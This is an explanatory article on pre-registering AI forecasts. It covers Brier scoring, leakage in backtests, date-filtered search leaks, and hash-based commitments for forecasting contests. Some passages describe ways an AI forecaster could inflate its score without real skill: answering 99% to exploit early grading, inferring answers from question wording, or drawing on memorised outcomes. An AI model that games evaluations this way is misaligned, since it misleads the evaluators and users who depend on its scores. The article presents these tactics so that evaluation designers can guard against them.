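# Pre-registering AI predictions and judgments before the outcome is known

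## Why a prediction must be fixed before the answer exists

Pre-registering a prediction means recording it and the rule for grading it, where nobody can change them, before the ground truth (the outcome or verified answer) is available. The practice comes from medicine, where researchers enter a clinical trial in a public register before they have results, and from psychology, where they file their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. In both fields, registered studies have reported fewer positive findings than unregistered ones. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed bringing the practice into machine learning, where researchers have many chances to adjust a test until the result looks good.

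AI forecasting also needs pre-registration because large claims about it have become believable. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported in September 2026 that an AI had for the first time won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest in forecasting all kinds of events. A company that says its system predicted something may well be right, but it is hard to tell whether the system just got lucky or the company wrote the prediction afterwards.

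### A test on fifty earnings reports

In October 2026 Samaya, a financial AI start-up, told a journalist at Fortune magazine that it could predict companies' quarterly results better than Wall Street analysts. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) describes the test that followed. Fortune and Samaya chose 50 companies from ten sectors that were due to report between October 26 and November 5. For each company, Samaya supplied a prediction of either revenue or earnings per share at least a day before the results were published. A spreadsheet listed these predictions beside the analysts' consensus, which is roughly the average of their forecasts.

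Samaya came closer than the consensus on 40 of the 50. It forecast revenue of $34.52 billion for Verizon, while the analysts expected $34.77 billion and the company reported $34.31 billion. Roberts also printed the misses, such as Yum Brands, where Samaya forecast $1.42 a share, the analysts expected $1.49, and the actual figure was $1.56.

Anadyr Horizon, a company that sells simulations of geopolitical crises, claims in an undated press release that its system predicted "core escalation dynamics of Russia's invasion of Ukraine 75 days in advance". The release doesn't include a copy of the prediction from the time, specify which dynamics counted as core, or list the other crises the system simulated. It also describes the success as occurring "in controlled simulations", which could mean that someone ran the model 75 days before the invasion, or years later from a reconstructed starting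 point. The claim could be true, but the release gives readers no way to check it.

Samaya's test is far better than that, but its headline figure of 40 out of 50 is less striking than it first appears, because companies usually report results above the consensus. Roberts (2026), in *Why companies’ earnings always seem to ‘beat’ consensus estimates*, treats this as an old strategy of chief executives, and FitzGerald (2026), in *Companies Beat Earnings 75.9% of the Time*, gives the rate. At that rate, someone who knew nothing about the companies could add a fraction of a cent to each consensus figure and be closer than the consensus for about 38 companies in 50, compared with the 25 expected by chance. The comparison is rough, since the rate covers earnings and Samaya's test mixed earnings with revenue. Samaya's individual forecasts also look better than this rule would produce. It correctly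 went below the consensus on Verizon, and on Palantir it forecast revenue of $2.30 billion when the analysts expected $2.18 billion and the company reported $2.31 billion.

The sceptic would also want to know that the choice of companies, and of revenue or earnings for each, was final before Samaya ran its model.

### What has to be fixed, and when

These doubts point to five things that a forecaster has to settle in advance.

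- The answer. This is the exact number, probability or verdict, and the forecaster has to record it before the ground truth is available to anyone who could pass it on.
- The system that gave the answer. The record should identify the version of the model, its instructions, the sources it could search and any part that people played. The developer fixes all this before the first answer, since otherwise a later model, or a human expert, can earn the credit under the same name.
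- The question. It needs an event, a date and a source that will settle it, written down before the system answers and preferably by somebody other than the forecaster.
- The grading rule. This covers the score, the baseline for comparison and what happens in awkward cases. It should be final before the answers come in, because a person who has seen the answers can already guess which rule will flatter them.
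- The list of all answers given. The forecaster has to close it before the first outcome arrives, and it has to include answers from versions of the system that the developer later dropped.

In the template from Hofman and colleagues, researchers state the research question, the outcome and how to measure it, the data, the metrics and the baselines before they train any model. They complete a second part before they open the data reserved for the final test. When the team had machine learning researchers try the template on a practice problem, several of them might have produced biased estimates without it. Services such as OSF and AsPredicted date-stamp such plans and let authors keep them private until they are ready to release them. The stamp therefore shows when a plan existed, but not how many other plans the author filed and never released.

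### Contamination, selective reporting and reinterpretation

A forecaster who has not fixed these items can make their record look better than it should in three ways. None requires an outright lie, and all three can happen by accident.

Contamination occurs when information about the outcome reaches the system before or while it answers. It can come through training data, search results, or the way somebody chose the questions. Fixing the answer before the outcome exists prevents this, because there is no outcome yet to leak. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied this principle in *ForecastBench*, a standing test of AI forecasters that asks only questions nobody can yet answer. An easier alternative is to ask about past events that fall after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data is supposed to contain nothing. They distrust this method, partly because cutoff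 dates are often estimates and later rounds of training can add newer facts. Fixing the system also matters, because otherwise a developer could regenerate a March answer in June with an updated model and keep the old date.

Selective reporting means showing the predictions that succeeded and leaving out those that failed. Suppose a developer has 1,024 versions of a system, and each guesses ten coin tosses at random. On average, one version will get all ten right. The developer can publish only that version's guesses, with a genuine date on each, and the announcement will be accurate. Preventing this requires more than timestamps. The system must be fixed in advance and its complete list of answers published, so that failed versions cannot be left out.

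Private reports of success have this weakness even when everyone involved is honest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays an account from someone who said they were beating the stock market by 25% with AI forecasts. The post says this "could be luck", but concludes that the story is true because the same person reported similar margins on the betting markets Kalshi and Polymarket. The story may be true, but people whose systems lost money had less reason to mention it. Scientific journals have the same problem. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, point out that a negative result takes effort to write up and earns few citations, so researchers don't publish it. Karger and colleagues address the problem by requiring every model to answer every question. They replace any missing answer with a neutral forecast, which is 50% on questions drawn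 from datasets and the crowd's own forecast on questions drawn from betting markets and forecasting sites.

Once the outcome is known, the forecaster or a sympathetic reader can reinterpret a prediction by deciding what it meant, what counts as its coming true, or how to score it. A vague phrase like "escalation dynamics" fits many wars. Precise wording in the question and answer removes most of that freedom, but a forecaster can still reinterpret exact numbers by choosing the grading rule late. Hofman and colleagues give an example from earlier work on predicting how often people re-post a message on social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be close to 100% accurate, because very few posts do and "no" is nearly always correct. When the task is instead to predict the number of re-posts, the same data and the same kind of model give predictions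 that account for only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both and publishes only the first result reports a true number but misleads readers about what the model can do. Fixing the question and the grading rule beforehand would have prevented this.

### Probabilities and the Brier score

Samaya's forecasts were single figures. Most tests of AI forecasters instead require a probability that something will happen, which makes it less obvious how to grade them. If a system gives an event a 70% chance and the event doesn't happen, the system was not clearly wrong. Weather forecasters faced this problem early. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that checking forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because meteorologists could not agree on a scale for how good a forecast was.

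The Brier score is now the usual scale for scoring forecasts. The forecast is a probability p between 0 and 1, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for one question is (p − o)², and the Brier score is the average over all questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

A forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and only the first happens. The scores are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.18. A second forecaster leans the same way on every event but with complete certainty, answering 1, 1 and 0. Those answers score 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.33, worse than answering 0.5 every time. Both forecasters leaned the right way on two of the three events, but the second has a worse average because they were certain about the one they got wrong.

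The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they really believe. Suppose the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; otherwise the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

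The forecaster controls only the first term, and it is smallest, at zero, when p = q.

Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the grader used the distance between p and o without squaring it. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance would expect a score of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and a better score of 0.30 from reporting 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Counting wins against the consensus, as in the Samaya test, has a related flaw. A forecaster who thinks a company will probably beat the consensus has the best chance of a win by naming a figure just above it, even when their honest estimate is much higher. Samaya's forecast for Palantir does not appear to use that tactic, but the scoring would have rewarded it.

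The second term, q(1 − q), is the part of the score that skill cannot reduce. It is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and about 0.05 for one with a 95% chance, so a forecaster can get a low Brier score by answering easy questions. Two forecasters' scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions, which is another reason to fix the list and not let anyone skip the hard ones.

### Forecasts of events and judgments about facts

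A system can also pre-register a judgment, which is a claim about something that is already true or false but that nobody has yet established. For example, it could judge whether a published finding will hold up when other scientists repeat the study. In 2012 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of researchers, began repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams report that only 36% of the repeats found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Each original effect was already real or not before anyone repeated the study, so a verdict recorded in 2012 would have concerned an existing fact.

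The same five items must be fixed in advance for a judgment as for a forecast, but the deadline is different. A forecast of an election must be recorded before the votes are counted. A judgment must be recorded before the check produces results that could leak. This can be well before publication, because the people running a replication learn how it went months before everyone else. The system may already have seen evidence about the answer, such as the size of the original sample, and using it is part of judging well. The judgment is contaminated only if the system has been exposed to the result of the check itself.

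Judgments also depend more heavily on the grading rule, because their ground truth comes from a procedure that can err. A replication can miss a real effect or confirm one that is much weaker than originally reported. In the psychology project, the effects were on average about half their original size. A system that called a finding "real but exaggerated" might pass or fail depending on which test of success the graders had written down.

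Somebody also has to pay for the check. Elections produce results whether or not anyone forecasts them, but most published studies are never replicated, and if a developer can choose which judgments to have checked, the problem of selective reporting returns. Once a full set of judgments has answers, the Brier score works as before. A judge who knew the overall 36% rate in advance and gave every study that probability would score 0.36 × 0.64, or about 0.23. A system would have to score lower than that to show that it could tell the sound studies from the others.

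## Contamination and the limits of testing on past events

Testing a forecaster on future events is slow. A developer who changes a system in January and tests it on a November election waits ten months to learn whether the change helped, and by then the underlying model is out of date. Researchers therefore usually run a backtest, asking the system to "predict" past events as if from an earlier date. They already know the outcomes, so they can grade the forecasts at once. Paleka, Goel and colleagues call forecasts of unresolved questions the gold standard in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), but accept that teams comparing many models cannot wait months for each result.

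A backtest measures forecasting only if the system knows nothing from after the pretended date, and this is hard to arrange.

### Questions that give away their own answers

Paleka and colleagues explain one kind of leak with a time traveller. A visitor from 2035 asks you whether anyone will find alien life before 2040, and the visitor already knows the answer. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that it was no.

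A model can sometimes infer the answer to a backtest question from the fact that the question has already resolved. Suppose a researcher in 2025 uses a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so the answer is no. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on resolved questions can rule out yes without knowing anything about her health, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage and found it in published datasets. One, from Halawi and colleagues (2024), contained questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could resolve so early only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the dataset had this flaw, as did at least 10% of a dataset from Tao and colleagues (2025). A model that spotted every such question in the second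 dataset could lower its Brier score by roughly a tenth without forecasting anything.

Questions that a language model writes afterwards from news articles can give away their answers, because news articles report what happened and seldom what didn't. One question in a dataset from Dai and colleagues (2025) asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in October, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small classifier, built on a 2021 language model, on questions of this kind without giving it any news. It got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, when always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. The classifier could not have known about events in 2024, so it must have picked up patterns in the wording. On questions from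 the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the same method scored 55% and 59%.

The remedy for logical leakage is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test. The question about the Queen would have become usable in 2026. This filter shrinks the dataset and doesn't remove questions that nobody would have asked at the time.

### Searching a past that keeps changing

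Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer. In a backtest, researchers usually set the search engine's date filter to the simulated forecast date and trust it to hide all later information.

Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6", limiting the results to pages from before 2020. One of the top results explained how the Electoral College works, although the date had no strong link to American politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, gave prominence to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even correctly dated pages can leak information about later events because the search engine ranks them by what matters today, so deleting every page that mentions a later event would not fix the problem.

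Even with a date filter, web searches often return pages that contain the answer. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, collected 393 resolved Metaculus questions and fetched about 100 pages for each through Google, with the filter set to the day the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that day, and for 41% a page directly revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. For a question about North Korean missile tests, for example, Google returned a missile database from 2017 that its owners had kept updating, and a 2016 article whose sidebar linked to news of a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal the answer by what it omits. A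 timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and lists no war shows that there was none by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues gave an open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, different sets of these pages and had it forecast 93 questions. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no search at all. With strongly leaking pages, the score improved to 0.108. They had chosen questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the effect over a whole dataset would be smaller. Leaks are also more common for older questions. About 46% of the pages from Google contained later information for questions that opened in 2021, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

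### Telling a model to forget

Even a system without search may have learned the outcome of an event after its stated knowledge cutoff, because developers publish cutoffs as a guide for users and do not guarantee them. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when Presidents Biden and Xi had met in 2023, and it replied that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. The date may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or counting only events after the model's release.

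Either precaution reduces the number of usable questions, which is already shrinking each year because training cutoffs have moved closer to release dates and new models replace old ones sooner. The remaining questions cover only short periods, and accuracy a few weeks ahead may be a poor guide to accuracy a year ahead.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether past events can be used to evaluate a model's forecasts if the model is told to ignore what it knows about them. The study used nine models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and 477 resolved Metaculus questions. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest cutoff among the nine models, so every model could have seen the answers. The other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model could have seen the answers. The models simply answered in one condition, and in another they were told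 to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, which was earlier than any of the outcomes. If they could follow this instruction, they should have done equally well on both groups of questions.

The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier score between the two groups. It closed 91% in business questions but 33% in politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data covers an election thousands of times and a quarterly sales figure only a few. Asking the models to write out their reasoning as well made little further difference. A reader could not have caught the leak by checking that reasoning. Models trained specifically to reason kept it free of later facts in 98.8% of cases, yet their remaining gap was 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the other models when answering directly.

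Early human forecasts on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older group and 0.243 on the newer one, a much smaller difference, which suggests that the later questions were not much harder. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek 0.136, although DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that neither could have seen.

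*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), an earlier paper by Zeyu Zhang and Bradly Stadie of Northwestern University, attributes this kind of failure to models' inability to judge when the facts they learned became known. It proposes having a separate program check the date of each claim before the model may use it.

It is less clear what the models in Li and colleagues' experiment had remembered. DeepSeek may have recalled the outcomes, or it may only have read the news from the autumn of 2024, which would have helped even a forecaster who didn't know the outcomes. The instruction prohibited using either, so it failed in both cases. But a researcher who wants to measure how much memorised outcomes inflate a score has to know which happened.

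### Skill, recency and leakage

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) divides a backtest score into skill, recency and leakage. Skill is what the test should measure. Recency is the legitimate advantage of fresh background knowledge. For example, a model whose training data ends in June has more relevant background for predicting events in July than in the following March. Leakage is the model's memory of the outcomes themselves.

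The usual check for contamination compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff and treats a better score on the older questions as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie showed that recency produces the same pattern. For each of five leading models, they used only ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after its cutoff, so that no outcome should have been in the training data. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and measured how far its squared error fell below that of the human crowd. Relative to the crowd, four of the five (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The usual check would have wrongly flagged all four for leakage.

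The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and so the shortest run of questions. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that same period, from March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was distinguishable from zero. They conclude that the gaps reflect how much time the questions span and that the stated cutoffs are sound. The second conclusion is weaker, because questions from March 2026 would postdate GPT-5's training data even if that data extended several months past its stated cutoff of September 2024. Some of GPT-5's original gap could therefore be real leakage, which Paleka and colleagues' longer safety margin would remove.

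Their main theorem does not depend on these five models. It says that no analysis of forecasts and outcomes alone can determine how much leakage there is. For any group of questions,

observed Brier score = honest Brier score − leakage,

where the honest score is what the model would have got from legitimate knowledge. After the cutoff, leakage is zero and the two scores are the same. Before the cutoff, researchers see only the observed score.

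Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on questions from after it. Leakage alone or recency alone could explain the difference of 0.05. Leakage could also be larger than 0.05, if the model would have scored 0.25 on the older questions without it. Since a Brier score without leakage can be anything up to 1, the leakage could be anywhere between 0 and 0.85. More questions would make the 0.15 more precise but would not narrow this range. For the same reason, a backtest can be contaminated even if the scores before and after the cutoff are identical.

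The theorem assumes nothing about how honest performance changes over time, so the range is wide enough to include leakage of 0.85, which nobody seriously expects. A researcher can narrow the range by making a reasonable assumption about that change, but the assumption has to come from outside the backtest.

### Why a faint memory is enough

A model need not remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie suppose that leaked information pulls the forecast some fraction w of the way from the honest probability p towards the outcome o, which is 1 or 0. The new forecast is (1 − w)p + wo, and its distance from the outcome is

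(1 − w)p + wo − o = (1 − w)(p − o).

The squared error is therefore (1 − w)²(p − o)², compared with (p − o)² for the honest forecast. The model saves

(p − o)² × [1 − (1 − w)²] = (p − o)² × w(2 − w).

A leak that moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the true outcome inflates the model's score by removing a share w(2 − w) of its squared error. Full recall (w = 1) removes all of the error, w = 0.5 removes 75%, and w = 0.3 removes 51%. For example, a model that would give 40% without the leak to an event that then happens has a squared error of 0.36. If a vague memory moves it halfway to the truth, it answers 70%, and the error falls to 0.09.

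By the same formula, leakage distorts scores most when the outcome is a surprise. If a model would have forecast 95% without leakage and the event happened, its error would have been only 0.0025, so leakage could barely improve its score. Surprises are also the questions on which a good forecaster should stand out.

To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two versions of one open-weight model on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text, mixed with invented news stories about 988 forecasting questions. The stories included the outcomes for one version, the informed model, and omitted them for the other. Each story appeared between 0 and 64 times. A single copy improved the informed model's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the other model's, 16 copies by about 0.04, and 64 copies by 0.063. The informed model had no advantage on questions for which it had no stories. With 64 copies,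 the gain on the hardest fifth of the questions was 13 times the gain on the easiest fifth. The formula overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model learned less from the stories. The formula also doesn't allow for misleading leaks, such as an article that confidently reports the wrong winner.

### Two repairs

Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to estimate leakage, both of which use outside information. They do not conclude that researchers should abandon backtests.

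One method uses a known training cutoff. A model's background knowledge should become outdated gradually, whereas its memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. If the Brier score suddenly worsens at that date, the size of the jump measures leakage. This method needs an accurate cutoff and measures only the leakage near it. The jump can also be too small, because a court case that ends just after the cutoff may have been effectively decided before it. In the twin experiment, the jump was too large, at 0.052, more than twice the true average gain of 0.024 on the planted questions. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". The informed model had learned to lean towards "no", which worsened its scores on later questions and so increased the jump.

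The other repair uses a clean control, a second model whose training ended before any of the test questions resolved. If the suspect model's Brier score worsens by 0.05 from the older questions to the newer ones, and the control's by 0.04, recency explains 0.04 and leakage the remaining 0.01. The researcher then adds 0.01 to the suspect's score on the older questions. The control doesn't have to forecast as well as the suspect, but its knowledge must go stale at the same rate. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the outdated GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control for a newer model, the method gave a leakage estimate of 0.055. With a better-matched control, it showed no significant leakage.

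With suitable controls, five models that had looked suspicious on the usual check showed no significant leakage. However, these tests could reliably detect only leakage above roughly 0.05 to 0.10, and even 16 copies of a story had a smaller effect than that in the twin experiment.

There was one jump, of 0.078, at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025, based on 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. Similar comparisons at dates with no cutoff gave jumps of up to 0.048, and with a different set of control models the GPT-5.5 jump was only 0.034 and not significant, so the evidence is only suggestive. The comparison that gave 0.078 used, as its reference, forecasts that two related models had submitted to ForecastBench before the outcomes were known. Old pre-registered forecasts are therefore also useful for auditing backtests, because they are among the few references that certainly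 contain no leaked outcomes.

### Replaying the past from a frozen archive

Researchers usually prevent leaks through search by replacing the live web with a fixed archive. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays resolved questions from the betting market Polymarket. The model can search a database of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments, which returns only those written before a chosen date. Each forecast can then be compared with the outcome and with the market price at the same moment, which is a human forecast. The team tested nine open-weight models, all older than the events in question, and access to the archive lowered the Brier score of eight of them. The largest relative improvement was 23%, for Qwen3-32B, from 0.234 to 0.179.

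Although the archive was sealed, the outcomes still influenced which questions were in the test. Ye and colleagues wanted questions that Reddit had discussed, so they had a language model judge how strongly the posts supported the side that eventually won, and they kept only markets with strong support. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, rightly object that this favours questions the archive already answers. A real forecaster also faces questions on which the available evidence points the wrong way, and this selection removes many of them. The measured benefit of searching is therefore probably inflated. Even so, searching made the models worse on entertainment questions, most of which were about whether a certain song would reach number one, because the models treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence.

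Wang and colleagues built a backtest, FABench, that avoids this form of selection. Its first version has 287 questions, asked as of July 1, 2026. Software finds events that were pending on that date, and for regular releases such as economic statistics, a fixed rule sets the threshold from earlier values. Some of the other questions were written by people or programs with access to the outcomes. The models search 20 million archived news pages, along with live web pages that pass a check by another language model. That model is given neither the question nor the answer and judges only whether the text was public before July 1. Searching the archive alone produced about four fifths of the improvement that the models got from both sources, which suggests that little leaked through the live pages.

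Memorised outcomes are harder to rule out. Developers released most of the tested models after July 1, though the stated cutoffs for their main training data were earlier. Wang and colleagues argue that none of the models seems to have memorised the outcomes, because without search even the best did only moderately better than answering 50% every time. The best model's result corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.20, against 0.25 for constant 50% answers. But by Zhang and Stadie's formula, a model with no skill would also score about 0.20 (0.25 × 0.9²) if leaked information moved its forecasts just a tenth of the way from 50% to the true outcome. Real skill is the more likely explanation, but the score is not enough to confirm it. With search, the five leading models scored within about 0.01 of one another, so leakage far too small for either repair to detect could change their order.

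### Speed against certainty

The best argument for backtests is that research needs quick feedback. A team can try ten ways of searching for evidence in a week, run each on the same questions, and see which helps. It can also vary the date from which a model is asked to forecast. Ye and colleagues had two models forecast the same markets at four points between opening and closing. *FutureSim* (2026) replays 88 days of news in order, so researchers can watch how a system revises its forecasts as articles arrive. A live test can use only the questions currently open, and Wang and colleagues point out that scores from different periods are hard to compare because the questions differ.

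A careful backtest may be good enough for choosing between two versions of a system, because many of its flaws affect both versions. The effects may differ in size, though, since a newer model has usually read more about the test period than an older one. A backtest is much weaker evidence that a system forecasts better than people do, because people who made their forecasts at the time had no leaked outcomes to draw on. Paleka and colleagues recommend live tests for claims of this kind. Zhang and Stadie, who worked to make backtests more reliable, also advise testing on future events whenever researchers can wait.

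If nobody knows the answer to a question yet, the answer cannot leak to the model, so the researcher does not have to trust the developer's stated training cutoff, filter the search results or find a matching control model.

A live test protects against contamination only until the outcome is known. After that, the question becomes a backtest question for every model that answers it, so a new model's answers to last year's questions cannot go in the same table as the forecasts that other models made at the time.

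A question can also be officially unresolved when somebody already knows the answer. Britain's economic output for the second quarter of 2026 was fixed by June 30, but the statistics office did not publish its first estimate until August 13. A leak from the office in July would have contaminated any later forecast.

Logical leakage can also return if the organisers grade too early. Suppose a live test asks in 2026 whether something will happen before 2036, and the organisers score whatever has resolved by 2027. Only questions with the answer yes can have resolved by then. A system can exploit early scoring by answering 99% to every such question, and its mistakes will not show up for years. The organisers can prevent this by scoring only questions whose deadlines have passed.

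Waiting for the outcome does not stop a system from copying human forecasts it finds online, or from gambling on one big event to top a leaderboard. It also protects against contamination only if the answers were given before the outcome. If the developer keeps the only copy of the forecasts, outsiders cannot tell a live test from a backdated backtest.

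## Sealing a prediction with a cryptographic commitment

Publishing a forecast is the simplest way to prove that it came before the outcome. A developer who needs to keep the forecast private until the event can instead publish a short code computed from it, then release the forecast afterwards. Anyone can then recompute the code and check that it matches.

The code comes from a hash function, a procedure that turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always produces the same hash, and even a small change to the text produces a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of the character 1 begins with 6b86b273, and the hash of 2 begins with d4735e3a. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a text from its hash other than guessing texts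 and hashing each one, and nobody has found two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

A commitment is a short published code that fixes a hidden message. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), it must be hiding, meaning that the code reveals nothing about the message, and binding, meaning that nobody can later open it to a different message. A forecaster can therefore keep a prediction secret until they choose to reveal it, but cannot change it after publishing the code.

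### Guessing a sealed percentage

A plain hash is binding but often not hiding. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an event at 73% and publishes the hash of "73". A rival can hash all 101 whole-number percentages from 0 to 100 in a fraction of a second and see which one matches.

The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the forecaster adds to the message before hashing and keeps secret for now. With a 128-bit salt, the rival would have to search 101 × 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3.4 × 10⁴⁰. At a trillion guesses a second, that would take about a billion trillion years. To open the commitment, the forecaster publishes both the 73 and the salt.

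The forecaster also has to mark where the answer ends and the salt begins. If the hashed text is "7305" followed by more random digits, the forecaster could later claim the answer was 73, with a salt beginning 05, or 7, with a salt beginning 305, and both would match the hash. In an app for sealed predictions described on the forum LessWrong, a developer who goes by George avoids this by putting a colon between the random number and the claim.

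Hash functions can also become less secure over time. George quotes a LessWrong user who sealed a prediction in 2011 with SHA-1, an older hash function. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A forecaster could use such a method to prepare two predictions with the same hash in advance and later reveal whichever came true, but the researchers' method does not let anyone change a prediction sealed in 2011.

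Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude helped find new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* lists follow-up attacks on several other algorithms, including SHA-1 but not SHA-256. A forecaster who wants a seal to last for decades can hash the same record with a newer function and have the new hash dated before anyone breaks the old function.

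### Proving the date

A hash fixes the text but carries no date, so somebody other than the forecaster has to record when it appeared.

A timestamp authority is a service that certifies that a hash existed at a given time. The forecaster sends it only the hash, so the authority never sees the prediction. The authority adds the time and signs the two together with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. People who rely on the timestamp have to trust that the authority had the right time and did not agree to backdate it.

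Public logs and blockchains reduce this dependence on one organisation. A public log is a list that its operator can add to but cannot alter unnoticed, because outsiders keep hashes of earlier versions. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers each store in full. Each new block of entries includes the hash of the block before it, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. The stated time of a Bitcoin block can be wrong by an hour or more, which matters for a forecast of this afternoon's share price but not for one about next year's election.

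A funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors back research projects, describes a tool called PRML that combines several of these methods. A developer may report that a model passed a safety test with a pass mark of 85%, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether the developer chose that mark before the test. PRML puts nine facts about the planned test into a file, hashes the file with SHA-256 and gets a timestamp from an independent authority. The developer can also add the hash to a public log. PRML can prove that the pass mark was set before the test, but it does not yet have a standard way to show which run of the test produced the result. Demand for such proof is still small. The appeal cites a documentation scheme whose pre-registration field was filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks.

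### One hash for thousands of forecasts

A developer can commit to 4,096 forecasts with one timestamp by using a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The developer hashes each forecast with its own salt, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 2,048. Each further round halves the number, and after twelve rounds one hash remains, called the root. Only the root needs a timestamp, because changing any forecast would change the root.

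To open one forecast, the developer publishes the forecast, its salt and the twelve hashes it was combined with on the way up the tree, which take up 384 bytes. A reader hashes the forecast with its salt, combines the result with each of the twelve hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root. The tree lets the developer open each forecast as its question resolves. Hashing all the forecasts as a single file would commit the developer to them equally well, but a reader would have to see all of them to check one.

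Every forecast needs its own salt because opening one forecast in a Merkle tree reveals the hash of its neighbour. Without a salt, anybody could work out the neighbouring forecast by hashing all 101 possible values, from 0 to 100 percent, and looking for a match. The root also doesn't show how many forecasts the tree contains, so a developer could commit to many and open only the accurate ones.

### A round of Foresight Arena

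*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a forecasting contest for AI agents that combines these elements. The contest runs on the Polygon blockchain through smart contracts, which are programs whose code and records anyone can inspect. In each round, every agent gets the same set of about seven yes-or-no questions, chosen from the most heavily traded on Polymarket.

An agent chooses a probability for each question, then hashes the probabilities together with the round number and a 256-bit salt. It must submit the hash before a deadline. The contest's standard agent does its research in the last ten minutes before the deadline so that its news is recent.

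At the deadline, the contest records Polymarket's current price for each question as the benchmark. These prices come from outside the blockchain, so this step depends on someone reporting them correctly. The agents then have a set period to reveal their probabilities and salts, and the contract recomputes each hash to check that it matches the one the agent committed. When the period ends, anyone can trigger the contract to read the outcomes from the blockchain records that Polymarket uses to pay its bettors. The contest leaves out questions that have not resolved.

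The contract then computes each agent's Brier score and its edge over the market. If b is the market price, p the agent's probability and o the outcome (1 or 0), the edge on one question is

(b − o)² − (p − o)².

Suppose the market price implies a 60% chance and the agent says 75%. The agent's edge is the market's squared error minus its own. If the event happens, the edge is 0.16 − 0.0625, or about 0.10. If it doesn't, the edge is 0.36 − 0.5625, or about −0.20. An agent that copies the price gets exactly zero, so the scoring doesn't reward copying the market. Sealing the predictions prevents agents from copying one another.

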